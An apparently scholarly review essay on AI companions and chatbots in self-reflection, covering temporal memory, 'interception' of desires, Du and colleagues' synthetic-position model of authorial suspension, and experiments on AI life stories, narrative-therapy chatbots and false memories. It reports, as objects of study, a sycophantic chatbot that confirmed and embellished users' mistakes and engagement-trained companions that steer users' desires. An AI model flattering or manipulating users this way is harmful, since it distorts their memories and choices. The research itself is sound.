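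The risks Leuenberger identifies are not equally serious. The stigma comes from other people's attitudes and would fade if companions became ordinary. The loss of empathy is a prediction about behaviour, which philosophy cannot confirm. Dependence on a company is a stronger objection, although friends also move away, change and die. Leuenberger replies that both people in a functional human relationship are invested in each other, whereas neither the companion nor the company is attached to the user. This reply has little force for people whose human relationships are not functional.

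She recommends that developers let users adjust how agreeable a companion is. This would suit someone who knows they want a tougher listener. But people deceiving themselves are unlikely to ask for more disagreement, and someone with low self-trust might choose a harsh setting because they think they deserve it. Developers could instead make the companion adapt to the situation, pushing back more on cruelty and responding more patiently to a hesitant account, but the company would then be deciding what each user needs.

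### The argument from time

A person who revisits a painful episode after six months often sees it differently. Kvietkute (2026), in *Conversational AI and the Temporal Ecology of Self-Reflection*, argues that people have long relied on such changes without having to arrange them. Their memories fade and reorganize, their point of view shifts, and friends who live through the same months may change their minds too. A conversation with a chatbot leaves a record that does not change in this way.

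In her example, someone falls out with a close friend, discusses it with a chatbot one evening, and concludes that they have always been the one who gives way. Some months later, the two have partly made up. The person has forgotten the exact words, and now sees that the friend often does the planning and that going along with it has been fairly comfortable. The transcript still contains the word "always", and the system may have saved a note about a strained friendship.

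A memory normally becomes harder to retrieve as it fades, but a transcript remains easy to consult. People then have to decide whether, when and how often to return to an old conclusion, and whether to try remembering the episode first. Kvietkute calls this "time work", a term from the sociologist Michael Flaherty. Because it takes effort, many people will leave it to the company's default settings. Some of it is also beyond their control. They can choose not to open an old transcript, but they cannot decide whether to consult a note that has already affected the AI's reply.

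Kvietkute's objection would apply even to a chatbot that took a week to reply, because it would not have lived through that week. A friend who heard about a quarrel in March may have seen both people several times by September, and her opinion in September reflects this. She also has to get on with them afterwards, so she has a stake in the account they settle on. A chatbot can repeat in September exactly what the user said in March. Kvietkute suggests that users may treat this repetition as a witness's testimony and give the old conclusion more weight than their present view. If so, people could defer to a chatbot about their own past after all, but she leaves this as a question for research.

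Part of the argument does not need a theory of lived time. The user could update the chatbot by telling it about the reconciliation, but it would still have only the user's version, which is the same gap Leuenberger identifies. The more distinctive part concerns the chatbot bringing up old conclusions without being asked.

Kvietkute acknowledges that diaries and letters have always preserved old opinions, and a therapist's notes do too. But a diary does not answer questions from an old entry, and a therapist can remember how upset the client was at the time.

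Fading is also probably not always good for people. Unpleasant memories tend to lose their emotional force faster than pleasant ones, as Kvietkute herself mentions. A woman thinking of going back to a violent partner may need to read what she wrote on the night she left. The record would also help her if he later denied what happened.

Rereading an old conclusion can revive a grievance or show someone how far they have moved on, and nobody yet knows how to predict which will happen. Kvietkute suggests that people put dates on their conclusions and try to recall an episode before looking it up. Both habits are easy to adopt, and the second gives people a current view to compare with the old one.

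### The intercepted self

While Kvietkute is mainly concerned with the past, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, consider what people will want next. They hold that a self has no fixed core of preferences and that its desires develop through its dealings with other people, places and tools. Generative AI works by prediction, so it can anticipate what someone would do or want before that person takes the initiative. Schiller and colleagues call this interception. It can affect what a person makes, as when a model drafts their letter, and the circumstances they act in, as when an assistant uses their email and calendar to plan the day. Companions can affect how people relate to themselves, and above all how they form desires.

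A companion trained to keep people engaged might try one approach after another until something captivated the user, and so arouse desires the user would not otherwise have developed. Schiller and colleagues describe two possible results. In the first, which they call the "essentialist self 2.0", the system caters to existing preferences so well that the user finds it hard to realize they want something different. Osler describes something similar on TikTok, where a passing interest in pottery brings more and more pottery videos, until the viewer thinks of pottery as a key part of who she is. In the second, the system exploits how changeable people are and keeps adapting to new desires. Companies might find a mixture of the two most profitable.

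Schiller and colleagues also partly defend shame. Users like companions because companions do not judge them. But Schiller and colleagues, following Jean-Paul Sartre, think people come to understand themselves partly because another human being can see them from outside, whereas a companion responds from within the user's own perspective. This is a fair point about a user who behaves badly and is never told so, but it has less force for someone like Susan, who has had more than enough of another person's judgment.

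If people form preferences only through dealing with others, there is no original desire for an AI companion to intercept. Many desires would never have formed without a particular friend or teacher. Schiller and colleagues note that public relations has tried to shape desires for decades, and say that AI can do so in a far more personalized way and without the limits of human labour. These differences are large, but they are differences of degree and do not explain which influences are bad.

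Another possible test comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whom Schiller and colleagues discuss in connection with AI assistants. In Frankfurt's view, people own a desire when they endorse having it. A willing addict, for example, owns the craving for a drug, but an unwilling addict does not. Users may not identify in this way with an action that an assistant planned and carried out, and may blame the assistant if it goes wrong. The test is less helpful with companions, because a companion that can influence what people desire may also influence which desires they endorse.

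The aim of the influence may be a better guide. Suppose the man once mentioned wanting his own workshop, and his companion brings it up whenever his replies get shorter, because the topic keeps him talking. He may come to want the workshop badly, and he may be right to want it. A friend who noticed his enthusiasm could have had the same effect. But if he started borrowing money for it, a good friend would ask how he meant to pay it back, while a system trained only to prolong the conversation would keep bringing up the workshop as long as he kept replying.

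## A psychological model of how authorship passes to the AI

A person who defers to a chatbot accepts its interpretation of their life. They may also hand over the work of weighing several interpretations and settling on one. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The synthetic position*, offer a psychological model of how this could happen. Their example is a final-year student who cannot choose between a secure post at home and a riskier one in another city. Late at night she asks a chatbot to argue both sides, and then to speak as the person she might be in ten years on each path. It does both fluently. By morning she has a clearer account of her situation than she could have produced alone, but the chatbot has laid out her options for her and she still has not decided.

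The model concerns people who turn to general chatbots, such as DeepSeek and Doubao, which Chinese students use, for help in deciding who to become. Du and colleagues have no data of their own, but they state their argument as six propositions and give a result that would count against each one.

### Dialogical Self Theory

The model belongs to Dialogical Self Theory, which the Dutch psychologist Hubert Hermans and two colleagues introduced in 1992. The theory treats the self as a collection of I-positions, each a standpoint from which a person can speak. In *Dialogical Self in a Complex World* (2015), Hermans describes the "I" as a first-person perspective, an idea he takes from William James and other American pragmatists. The "position" comes from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin and means that this perspective is always located in relation to others. The student can speak as a daughter,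 as an ambitious graduate or as someone tired of moving house. Other people also become positions inside the self. The student can imagine what her mother would think of the second city and argue back, even while her mother is asleep.

The self would be chaotic if its positions all acted independently. Hermans (2020), in *Foreword by Hubert Hermans*, describes two positions that prevent this. From a meta-position, which he compares to the view from a helicopter, a person sees the other positions together and how they affect one another. A promoter position, such as a sense of mission or "I as never giving up", gives the others a common direction over a long period.

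From a meta-position, the student might notice that the daughter and the tired mover always speak up together. A promoter position might then lead her to decide that she wants to learn a trade properly while she is young, and to judge both offers by that goal. Du and colleagues call the promoter position the nearest thing the self has to an author.

On this theory, a position develops only when another resists it. If one voice drowns out the rest, or the voices stop answering each other, the person gets stuck.

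### The synthetic position

Hermans and others had treated the internet as a channel that brings more human voices into the self. A chatbot is different, Du and colleagues argue, because it does the talking. When someone uses it to work out who to become, it takes up a place in the self that they call a synthetic position. This has four properties:

- Protean: the mother in the student's head always sounds like her mother, but a chatbot can speak as the mother, the future self and the feared self within a minute.
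- Frictionless: developers build chatbots to be accommodating, so by default the student never has to face someone who holds out against her.
- Simulated in its opposition: a chatbot can argue that she should stay at home, but it has nothing at stake and will not miss her if she goes.
- Authored elsewhere: the voices come from a system that other people trained, on other people's writing and partly for their own purposes. They respond to her without growing out of her own way of making sense of things.

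People show all four features too. A novelist writes in many voices, a flatterer offers little resistance, an actor plays opponents, and any adviser's advice comes from outside. Du and colleagues reply that people rarely combine all four and can always break off. The flatterer loses patience, the actor drops the role, and arguing with the adviser has consequences. The listener then meets a person who is more than the voice they were using, whereas a chatbot, on this account, consists only of its voices.

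For support, Du and colleagues cite *Does ChatGPT4 have a dialogical self?* (Matusov, Smith and Shugurova, 2024), which concluded that ChatGPT produces impersonal "it-positions" instead of I-positions. That study centred on one researcher's own exchanges with ChatGPT, so it offers evidence about the system but none about its effect on users.

The lack of friction is the property most likely to change, because developers now try to reduce sycophancy and a chatbot with persistent memory can seem to hold a settled view of its user. By Du and colleagues' criterion, this apparent view offers no real resistance as long as the user can override it at will, but a system that kept to its commitments even when doing so had drawbacks would begin to fall outside the category. However, users cannot override a saved note if they don't know it affected the reply, so a chatbot could give way whenever they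 object and still influence them the rest of the time.

### Authorial suspension

Consulting a chatbot is easier than holding several opposed positions in mind. According to the model, people who habitually consult one come to leave it to the chatbot to survey those positions and draw them together. Du and colleagues call this synthetic promotion, because the chatbot takes over the work of the promoter position. The result is authorial suspension, a state in which a person can describe many possible selves fluently but does not feel like their author. "Suspension" means both that the person is left hanging, busy but not getting anywhere, and that the question of what to do stays open.

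The state has three signs:

- The student can explain her options very well to a friend, yet the explanation does not feel like hers.
- She has been through every argument on both sides and still commits to nothing.
- Without the chatbot, she finds the thinking harder and also cannot get an overview of her options at all.

A single night of using a chatbot is not enough to cause authorial suspension. Friends and supervisors often give people descriptions of themselves that feel foreign at first, and people make these their own by testing them, keeping some parts and rejecting others. In authorial suspension, the person never makes the description their own because they have delegated that testing to the chatbot. This can happen even if they don't regard the chatbot as an authority. Du and colleagues compare it to no longer memorizing phone numbers, a change that people notice when they lose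 their phone.

Authorial suspension resembles moratorium, but someone in moratorium does the exploring and weighing themselves. It also differs from diffusion, in which a person has disengaged from the question, because the student thinks about little else. She may also be capable of self-authorship but not be exercising it. An interviewer would struggle to tell suspension from moratorium, because people who have thought honestly for months and still can't decide may also feel that none of the arguments are theirs.

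### Six propositions

Du and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on the chatbot's "structural location", its place among a person's inner voices. The chatbot may be an ordinary voice that the person answers like any other, or it may occupy the promoter or meta-position. Two students who each spend five hours a week with a chatbot could therefore end up in very different states.

| Proposition | Prediction | What would count against it |
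|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditional effect | Habitual use for self-reflection increases suspension only if the chatbot is in the promoter or meta-position. | Users who install it as promoter show no more suspension than similar users who do not. |
| 2. Mediation | Use has this effect because the person hands over the work of integration. | Suspension rises with use, but measures of who does the integrating stay the same. |
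| 3. Location over volume | Location decides the outcome, and the amount of use does not. | The effect that runs through handing over is the same in both locations, or the amount of use still predicts suspension once researchers control for location and handing over. |
| 4. Aggregation | The average association in a population depends on how often the chatbot acts as promoter. | The association in promoter conversations is not positive or not larger than in the others, or the average does not follow the mix. |
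| 5. Dissociation | A chatbot in the promoter position can make a life story more coherent while lowering the person's authorship of it. | Coherence and authorship move together. |
| 6. Reversibility | People recover by dealing with others who resist them and by taking back the integration. They need not give up the chatbot. | Dealing with such people changes nothing, or only using the chatbot less helps. |

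Testing the whole model would require four separate measurements. Researchers could measure the amount of use from logs, location with a questionnaire, the handing over from recordings of people thinking aloud as they decide, and suspension from the three signs. Du and colleagues use the test without the chatbot only to measure suspension, so that the same task does not measure both the cause and the outcome.

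The second proposition is still partly circular. Du and colleagues describe suspension as a state in which a person has delegated the integration, so suspension and delegation will occur together to some extent by definition. The proposition is informative only if researchers identify suspension by signs that could also appear in someone who had delegated nothing, such as an unanswered job offer.

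### How an average can hide the effect

The fourth proposition comes with a formula. Let δP be the association between use and suspension in conversations where the chatbot acts as promoter, and δO the association in conversations where it is an ordinary voice. If p is the proportion of promoter conversations, the association in the whole population is

δ(p) = pδP + (1 − p)δO

The model requires δP to be positive and larger than δO, but δO can be positive, negative or zero. With the invented values δP = 0.4 and δO = −0.2, more use goes with more suspension in promoter conversations and less suspension in the other kind. If a third of conversations are promoter conversations, the average association is (1/3 × 0.4) + (2/3 × −0.2) = 0. Researchers who recorded only hours of use would mix these two opposite associations and could conclude that chatbots make no difference.

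With the same invented values, the average is −0.14 in a population where a tenth of conversations are of the promoter kind, which makes chatbots look helpful, and +0.1 where half are, which makes them look harmful. Two research teams studying these two populations could therefore contradict each other without either making a mistake.

In general, the average is zero when p = −δO / (δP − δO). This gives a proportion between 0 and 1 only if δO is negative. If δO were +0.1, for example, no mixture could average to zero.

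The two associations might change with the mix, although the formula assumes they don't. If most of a student's friends let chatbots settle their decisions, fewer of them will question how she made hers, and δP could rise along with p. A raw correlation can also differ from the weighted average. If people who treat the chatbot as a promoter both use it more and have more suspension to begin with, pooling everyone would produce a positive correlation even at p = 1/3.

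The proposition explains null results, but it also fits almost any average. Du and colleagues accept that a null result from one population is not evidence for or against it. To test it, researchers would have to sort the conversations by type, estimate both associations, and repeat this in populations with different mixes of types.

### Coherence without authorship

Du and colleagues consider the fifth proposition the easiest to test because it does not require measuring structural location. Graduating students could write about a life decision. Some would write on their own, while others would have a chatbot pull the considerations together and adopt the result. Outside raters would rate how coherent each account was. The students would rate how much it felt like their own, and a researcher would mildly challenge them to see whether they stood by it.

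Du and colleagues predict that accounts written with the chatbot will score higher on coherence and lower on authorship, or felt ownership. To use invented numbers, coherence might rise from 5 to 7 out of ten while authorship fell from 8 to 5. A researcher who coded only the texts, as most researchers on narrative identity do, would report an improvement. Du and colleagues would count the prediction as confirmed only if the two scores moved in opposite directions by a margin fixed in advance. They do not explain what to conclude if coherence rose and authorship did not change.

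Half of the prediction has indirect support. According to *The convergence paradox*, a theoretical article, experiments have found that people feel less ownership of text they produce with AI, even when they formally claim to be its author. Their sense of ownership returns as they put more of themselves into the work.

However, this finding also suggests that the proposed test is too easy to pass. Chatbots write well-organized prose, and people feel less attached to prose they did not write, so a letter of complaint to a landlord might produce the same result. *Owning what one did not make* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the model, separates three meanings of "authorship": feeling that a work is one's own, feeling like the agent behind it, and being answerable for it. A manager can answer for an email that a secretary wrote. The student might likewise disown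 the wording and stand firmly behind the choice, which would hardly be a loss of self-authorship.

A stricter version would take the text away, wait a month and ask her to explain her decision to someone who disagrees with it. If she gave reasons and could say which of the chatbot's points she had rejected, she would have made the account her own. The study would also need a comparison group whose accounts had been edited by a person, to show whether the chatbot had any effect beyond good editing.

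### Location and cause

The other propositions are harder to test. To test the one about structural location, Du and colleagues propose the Personal Position Repertoire, which Hermans (2003) illustrates with a therapy client in *The Construction and Reconstruction of a Dialogical Self*. The client picks from about 50 internal positions and 40 external ones, adds others, and rates from 0 to 5 how prominent each internal position is in relation to each external one. A researcher could add a chatbot to the external list. But the ratings show which positions are prominent together, and a prominent position doesn't necessarily direct the others.

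The client, a 38-year-old man whom Hermans calls Richard, chose his avoidant side as the position to examine. He and the two professionals working with him concluded only in later sessions that his perfectionism, which he disliked discussing, had more influence. If all three could misjudge this at first, a student filling in a form may not know which position her chatbot occupies. *Self dialogico*, a review of the theory, leaves open the more basic questions of how to observe the self in dialogue and whether a meta-position is possible at all.

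Du and colleagues also use "location" in two ways. They define it as a lasting disposition that researchers should measure independently of any particular conversation, but their formula sorts individual conversations by location. The student might let a chatbot decide where she lives and then argue with it about whom to marry.

Even a good measure would leave the direction of causation unclear. Someone may put the chatbot in charge because they already find it hard to decide. Du and colleagues think this equally plausible and accept that their designs cannot rule it out. An experimenter can tell people to question a chatbot's suggestions or to adopt its conclusion, but this changes what they do that day, not the role the chatbot usually has in their thinking.

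A study of student writers shows that the worry is realistic. Du and Yu (2026; a different Du), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, surveyed 387 undergraduates in Chinese language and literature up to four times over an academic year. When a student's confidence in their creative writing fell below their own usual level, their reliance on AI tended to be higher at the next survey (standardized coefficient −0.276). The path from reliance to later confidence was much weaker (−0.085) and not statistically significant. But the study had only about a 53% chance of detecting an effect that small, so reliance may erode confidence as well. Confidence in creative writing is very different from identity, but the same method, which compares people with their own average over time, would be a good way to test the model.

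Du and colleagues use the example of Chinese students who entered university in 2023, when domestic chatbots became publicly available, and will graduate in 2027. They cite a national survey of 3,129 undergraduates in which nearly all used such systems and close to a quarter had sought comfort from them when feeling low. These figures show that students have the opportunity to hand over decisions, but nobody yet knows how many do.

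Du and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of China also exposes their assumption that individuals ought to integrate their own lives. Where people share that work more widely, delegating it may not be a loss. Du and colleagues argue that families and traditions supply only material, which the person must still weigh and can refuse. But many parents also make the decision. If the student's father had told her to take the post at home and she had gone along with it, he would have done the integrating.

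### Scaffold or substitute

Children who reminisce with a parent gradually internalize the skill, and the psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that mental operations in general develop this way. A chatbot that sets two futures side by side might also teach the student to do this herself. Du and colleagues accept the possibility, but point out that a scaffold comes down as the learner's skill grows. They conclude that the chatbot was never a scaffold if the student cannot get an overview without it.

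Richard's therapy fits Vygotsky's view. His therapists encouraged him to do small things that would barely trigger his perfectionism, such as cycling and watching birds, and he remarked that they accepted him. In *Dialogische Selbsttheorie*, Hermans (2018) describes how Richard moved from being accepted by them to accepting himself. In his earlier account of the case, Hermans counts the therapists as part of Richard's meta-position. So other people can do part of the integration for a while and leave the person better at it.

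Hermans also allows the promoter position to come from outside, such as from a parent, a hero or a character in a book. He thinks the most inspiring teachers are those whom students adopt as promoters. An outside promoter is therefore not a sign of trouble in the original theory. Du and colleagues could answer that a teacher resists. A character in a novel cannot argue, but she also does not change to suit the reader, which may be enough resistance.

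For classrooms, Du and colleagues recommend having the chatbot produce positions that students then attack together with classmates and teachers. A single test without the chatbot would not make clear whether this practice builds a skill. Someone could fail it while still learning, just as a child three weeks into riding with stabilizers falls over when a parent removes them. Most people would also struggle to reconstruct a whole night's arguments without notes, whoever wrote the notes. Researchers would have to repeat the test over months and compare chatbot users with people who had worked things out in a notebook. If the student needed less help with her next big decision than with this one, the chatbot would have been a scaffold, even if she had failed the test the morning after.

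## Experiments on retelling and remembering the past with AI

In an early experiment on AI and life stories in 2023, the psychologists Abigail Blyler and Martin Seligman of the University of Pennsylvania asked volunteers to write down 50 thoughts over 48 hours, as they came to mind. They gave GPT-4 each person's thoughts and demographic details, such as age and education, and had it write a narrative about that person. Of the 26 people who completed the study, 25 rated their narrative completely or mostly accurate, 19 found it surprising, and 19 said they had learned something about themselves.

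People are easily impressed by descriptions of themselves, however. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them the same character sketch, as if it were their own result. He had put it together largely from an astrology book. On average, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, in which people see a description that would fit almost anyone as specific to them.

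GPT-4's narratives were probably more specific than Forer's sketch, since they drew on the volunteers' real thoughts. To find out how much more specific, Blyler and Seligman would have needed to show each volunteer two narratives, their own and one about someone of similar age and background, without saying which was which. The result of 25 out of 26 would mean very little if people rated the stranger's narrative almost as highly.

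Even a narrative that passed this test might only be a good summary. If the man who left chemistry wrote down ten thoughts about owning a workshop, he would agree that he wants one. He would have much less basis for judging an explanation of why he wants it, but explanations like that turn a list of thoughts into a life story.

Blyler and Seligman also reversed the procedure, giving only the narrative to GPT-4 in a new session and asking for 25 thoughts that such a person might have. This time 14 of the 26 volunteers rated the result completely or mostly accurate, so they were not simply agreeing with everything. As the Barnum effect predicts, specific thoughts are easier to reject than broad themes. Blyler and Seligman concluded that a person's narrative identity causes their thoughts. But a good summary of a diary would also let a reader guess some of its other entries, even though the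 summary did not cause them.

### Life as a hero's journey

Later experiments had people do more of the work and measured how they felt afterwards. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues report an experiment with 2,922 people. They preregistered it, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. One chatbot helped users retell their lives as a hero's journey. Three others had users savour a good experience, express gratitude to a friend or relative, or reflect on what gave their lives meaning. The other participants talked to a control chatbot, which a conference abstract by Schoene, Lyubomirsky and colleagues (2026) describes as neutral.

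All four chatbots improved people's mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning compared with the control, and reduced anxiety and depressed feelings. People who were very anxious or depressed at the start benefited too. Users also became more interested in seeing a human therapist, including some who had been unwilling. Schöne and colleagues describe the gains as short-term and warn that they do not apply to all emotional support from AI.

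The control group makes this much stronger evidence than a set of accuracy ratings, because it rules out the explanation that talking to any chatbot makes people feel better. Participants may still have guessed what the researchers hoped for, since someone who has just discussed the meaning of their life can probably tell why they are then asked how meaningful it is. With five groups of about 580 people each, the experiment would also usually detect a difference as small as a sixth of a standard deviation, which few people would notice in themselves.

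These results are weaker evidence about life stories than the hero's journey might suggest. The gratitude chatbot improved all these outcomes just as well, even though thanking a friend does not require anyone to reinterpret their past. Retelling one's life may help because, like the other exercises, it directs attention to something good.

The hero's journey exercise is older than the chatbot. It divides the plot into seven elements: a protagonist, a shift in circumstances, a quest, allies, a challenge, a transformation and a legacy. In the original version, as its developers explained in Scientific American, participants identified each element in their own lives and then combined them into a story. In six studies with more than 1,700 people, those who did the exercise tended to find their lives more meaningful. The developers also reported that the full hero's journey was associated with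 more meaning than a simple redemption story.

Part of the link between heroic stories and meaning may come from similar questions on the scales used to measure them. In a survey of 592 people, those who saw their life as more of a hero's journey also found it much more meaningful (standardized coefficient 0.74). But people report whether their lives have a clear objective on the hero's journey scale, and whether they have goals that keep them going on the meaning scale. The researchers checked that the two scales were statistically distinct. After they had accounted for nine related traits, such as grit and openness to experience, adding the hero's journey scale raised the explained share of variation in meaning from 59% to 63%.

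The experiments avoid this problem by comparing people who did the exercise with people who did not, but their results may partly reflect what people had just written. *Can LLMs model meaning in restorying interventions?* reports that language models can reproduce the effect of the exercise in simulations. The models had only the words of the stories, so the words alone are enough to predict higher ratings of meaning. A person who has just written that they overcame a great challenge and will leave a legacy may likewise feel that they can't very well call their life meaningless right afterward. The exercise would then have a real but perhaps brief effect on their answers.

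Neither the Stanford experiment nor the original studies compared the chatbot with the written exercise. A direct comparison would matter for self-authorship, because people doing the written version have to decide for themselves what counts as their quest, while a chatbot can suggest one. A chatbot can also offer the same seven-part plot to millions of people, including some who have had no transformation and are content without one.

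In another experiment, 334 people talked to a chatbot and 193 wrote journal entries, on the same randomly assigned topics. Those who talked to the chatbot were happier afterwards than those who wrote, particularly if the topic was a negative one such as guilt. The chatbot matched their mood but was consistently a little more positive, and their own messages became more positive over the conversation. This may be useful for people who brood, but a chatbot that keeps lifting the mood may also cut short the exploring that seems to help people grow through bad experiences.

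### Films of past and future selves

A trial with 181 Chinese undergraduates with mild to moderate symptoms of depression is relevant to whether a life story should include the bad parts. Over five days, the students used AI to make short videos of their past, present and future selves, then joined these into a "self-film". The researchers randomly assigned some students to show only an ideal version of themselves and others to show a conflict and its resolution. They also varied whether the instructions emphasized independence, interdependence (close ties with others) or neither.

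Depressive symptoms fell more among students who included a conflict than among those who showed only the ideal. Students who included a conflict also became more hopeful, told more coherent narratives and felt more connected to their future selves. Symptoms fell most among students who combined a conflict with interdependent values. That last result could easily change in a repeat of the trial, because the six groups had only about 30 students each, though a story about close ties could plausibly suit many of these students better than one about a lone hero.

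This is good evidence that the plot matters, but it doesn't show whether AI helps, because every student used it. Students who wrote about a conflict with pen and paper might have improved just as much. The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, normally covers the previous two weeks, so many of the students' answers at the end of the five-day programme would have included days before it began.

Video also poses a risk of false memories that written stories do not pose. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab showed people images, then later showed some of them altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections of the originals as the control group, and were more confident in them. A self-film contains invented footage of the maker's past. A student who watches herself at eight in a kitchen the software made up may later struggle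 to picture the real one, though the trial did not measure this.

### Who does the writing

Three other tools divide the work between the person and the AI in different ways. *StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that interviews people and writes their autobiographies. *REMINI* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that joins a group chat between two friends, partners or relatives and helps them reminisce about something they did together. *Reframe Your Life Story* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces INT, a chatbot that imitates a narrative therapist. All three tools ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

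| Tool | Who writes the story | Real users | Simulated users | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StorySage | The AI drafts it and the user edits | 28 | 4 | A simpler AI autobiographer |
| Remini | The two people write it, and the AI asks questions and summarizes | 48, in 24 pairs | None | A chatbot that gave only simple prompts |
| INT | The user tells it, and the AI guides the reinterpretation | 230 | 260 | Seven language models told to act as therapists, and simpler versions of INT |

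**StorySage** was first tested on simulated users. A language model played four people with Wikipedia biographies, among them the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, and answered questions over ten sessions. StorySage's drafts included 96% of the memories it had collected, compared with 62% for a simpler system. Such a test can show whether the software leaves out memories, but not how people feel about reading their own life stories.

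The real users were freelancers, whom Talaei and colleagues paid to spend about half an hour with the system. Fourteen used StorySage and 14 began with the simpler system. On a seven-point scale, the StorySage group's median rating was two points higher for being able to guide the conversation, and one point higher for the completeness of the autobiography and for overall satisfaction. They could skip questions, choose topics for the next session and edit the draft, which probably explains why they felt more in control. They did not rate their autobiographies as significantly more accurate.

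Some users of both systems complained that the text exaggerated their emotions. One woman, who had answered in short sentences, said "the tone of writing didn't feel like me". If the man says he failed chemistry twice and took a summer job, and the draft describes a devastating blow to his sense of self, the draft has changed what the failure meant. He can correct the sentence, but he may keep it if he thinks it sounds better than what he remembers. Another user said that StorySage had written a better biography than she could have.

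**Remini** asks two people to each write their own account of a happy memory they share, and then to read each other's. It then asks them for details, feelings and what the event meant to them. It replies only when one of them calls on it. Pairs who used Remini recorded about three times as many details as the comparison pairs. Their positive mood rose by 9 points on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 4.4 points in the other group.

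Participants spent a median of 57 minutes reminiscing with Remini and 30 minutes with the other chatbot. Nearly another half hour of reminiscing with a close friend would cheer up most people, whichever chatbot they used. Time alone explains the extra detail less well, because detail increased by more than time did. Participants' ratings of their relationship and closeness rose in both groups, with no clear advantage for Remini. Some of the other tests treated the 48 participants as independent, although two people in the same conversation affect each other, and this makes the results look more certain than they are.

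One of the main weaknesses of a chatbot as co-author is that it has only the user's account to work from. Remini addresses this by including a second person, who can supply a forgotten detail or object to an invented one. The accounts may still be too rosy, since the chatbot asks only for happy memories and praises whatever the pair come up with. A couple trying to agree on why they nearly separated would be a much harder test of the design.

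### A simulated narrative therapist

**INT** is more ambitious. The therapists Michael White and David Epston developed narrative therapy in the 1980s for people whose stories about themselves had come to revolve around a problem. The therapist first helps the client talk about the problem as separate from themselves, so "I'm a quitter" might become a question about when quitting first got a hold on them. The two then look for events the old story leaves out, such as a time the client stayed when leaving would have been easier, and build a new story around them. Finally, they bring in people who would recognize the client in it. The client is supposed to be the expert on their own life throughout.

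INT turns this into a procedure. Before each reply, it works out which of four stages the conversation has reached and how deeply the client is ready to reflect. It then retrieves five examples of expert therapists' replies and writes its own in a similar style.

Feng and colleagues tested INT with 260 simulated clients. GPT-4o played the clients and also acted as the judge. In the main study with real people, 200 participants, mostly students, each discussed a personal problem with one of ten systems for at least half an hour. Only 20 used the full version of INT. They gave it an average of 3.25 out of 5 for therapeutic quality, compared with 2.72 for GPT-4o without the special procedure. INT did best at helping people find an alternative story (3.42 against 2.52) but was no better than GPT-4o at reassuring them.

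Results with simulated clients were a poor predictor of results with real users. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, scored close to INT with simulated clients (3.57 to INT's 3.71), but real users gave it only 2.59. Feng and colleagues suspect that simulated clients are too compliant. If a client accepts any new story after a few encouraging questions, any therapist will score well.

They also counted "innovative moments", in which a client says something that goes against the problem story. Psychotherapy researchers distinguish early moments, such as criticizing the problem, from advanced ones, such as describing how one has changed. In human therapy, clients who move from early to advanced moments tend to have better outcomes. With real users, advanced moments made up 19.4% of the words in INT's conversations and 10.8% of the words in GPT-4o's.

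Much of this difference may come from INT's shorter replies, because the percentages are shares of all the words in a conversation, including the chatbot's. In a follow-up with 30 people, INT's replies averaged 66 words and users' messages to it 39, compared with 113 and 32 for GPT-4o. At those lengths, users wrote about 37% of the words with INT and about 22% with GPT-4o, so advanced moments would be roughly half of what users wrote in both cases. This is only a rough check, because the lengths and the moments come from different sets of conversations, but it suggests that INT's users did not change their stories more per word they wrote than GPT-4o's users did.

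Still, a chatbot that talks less and gets people to say more could be a better co-author just because its shorter replies leave users more room to interpret their own stories. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether INT's users felt better or whether the new stories lasted. They say longer studies are needed to establish whether innovative moments with an AI improve well-being.

### False memories

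A chatbot that helps someone reinterpret an event could also change what they remember of it. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a camera outside the shop where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

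Some participants answered these questions on a form, and some answered a chatbot with a fixed script. The rest talked to a chatbot that used a language model, which Chan and colleagues had instructed to agree with whatever people answered. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot told them they were right, speculated about what the camera had recorded of the vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. The table gives the average number of false memories, out of a possible five.

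| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Agreeing chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Both chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference between 1.34 and 1.82 is probably due to one of them agreeing and elaborating. This makes the experiment close to a direct test of how sycophancy affects memory. When a person made a small mistake, the agreeing chatbot turned it into a vivid memory that the person was confident in. After a week the gap with the control group had narrowed, because people also develop false memories without any help, but those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot were still more confident in theirs.

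Chatbots can also introduce errors in ordinary discussion. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and then read a summary of it, discuss it with a chatbot or do neither. Some of the summaries and chatbots were accurate, and others included false details. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the misleading summary had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Hedrih also reports that people who talked to the misleading chatbot recalled fewer true points and felt less sure of them. Each group had only 36 people, and the memory test came straight after the conversation.

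These participants were remembering a two-and-a-half-minute video of a stranger's robbery, or an article on a topic such as drug development that, as Hedrih points out, had no particular personal relevance. People have seen far more of their own lives than the participants saw of the robbery, have often told the important episodes before, and can ask others who were there.

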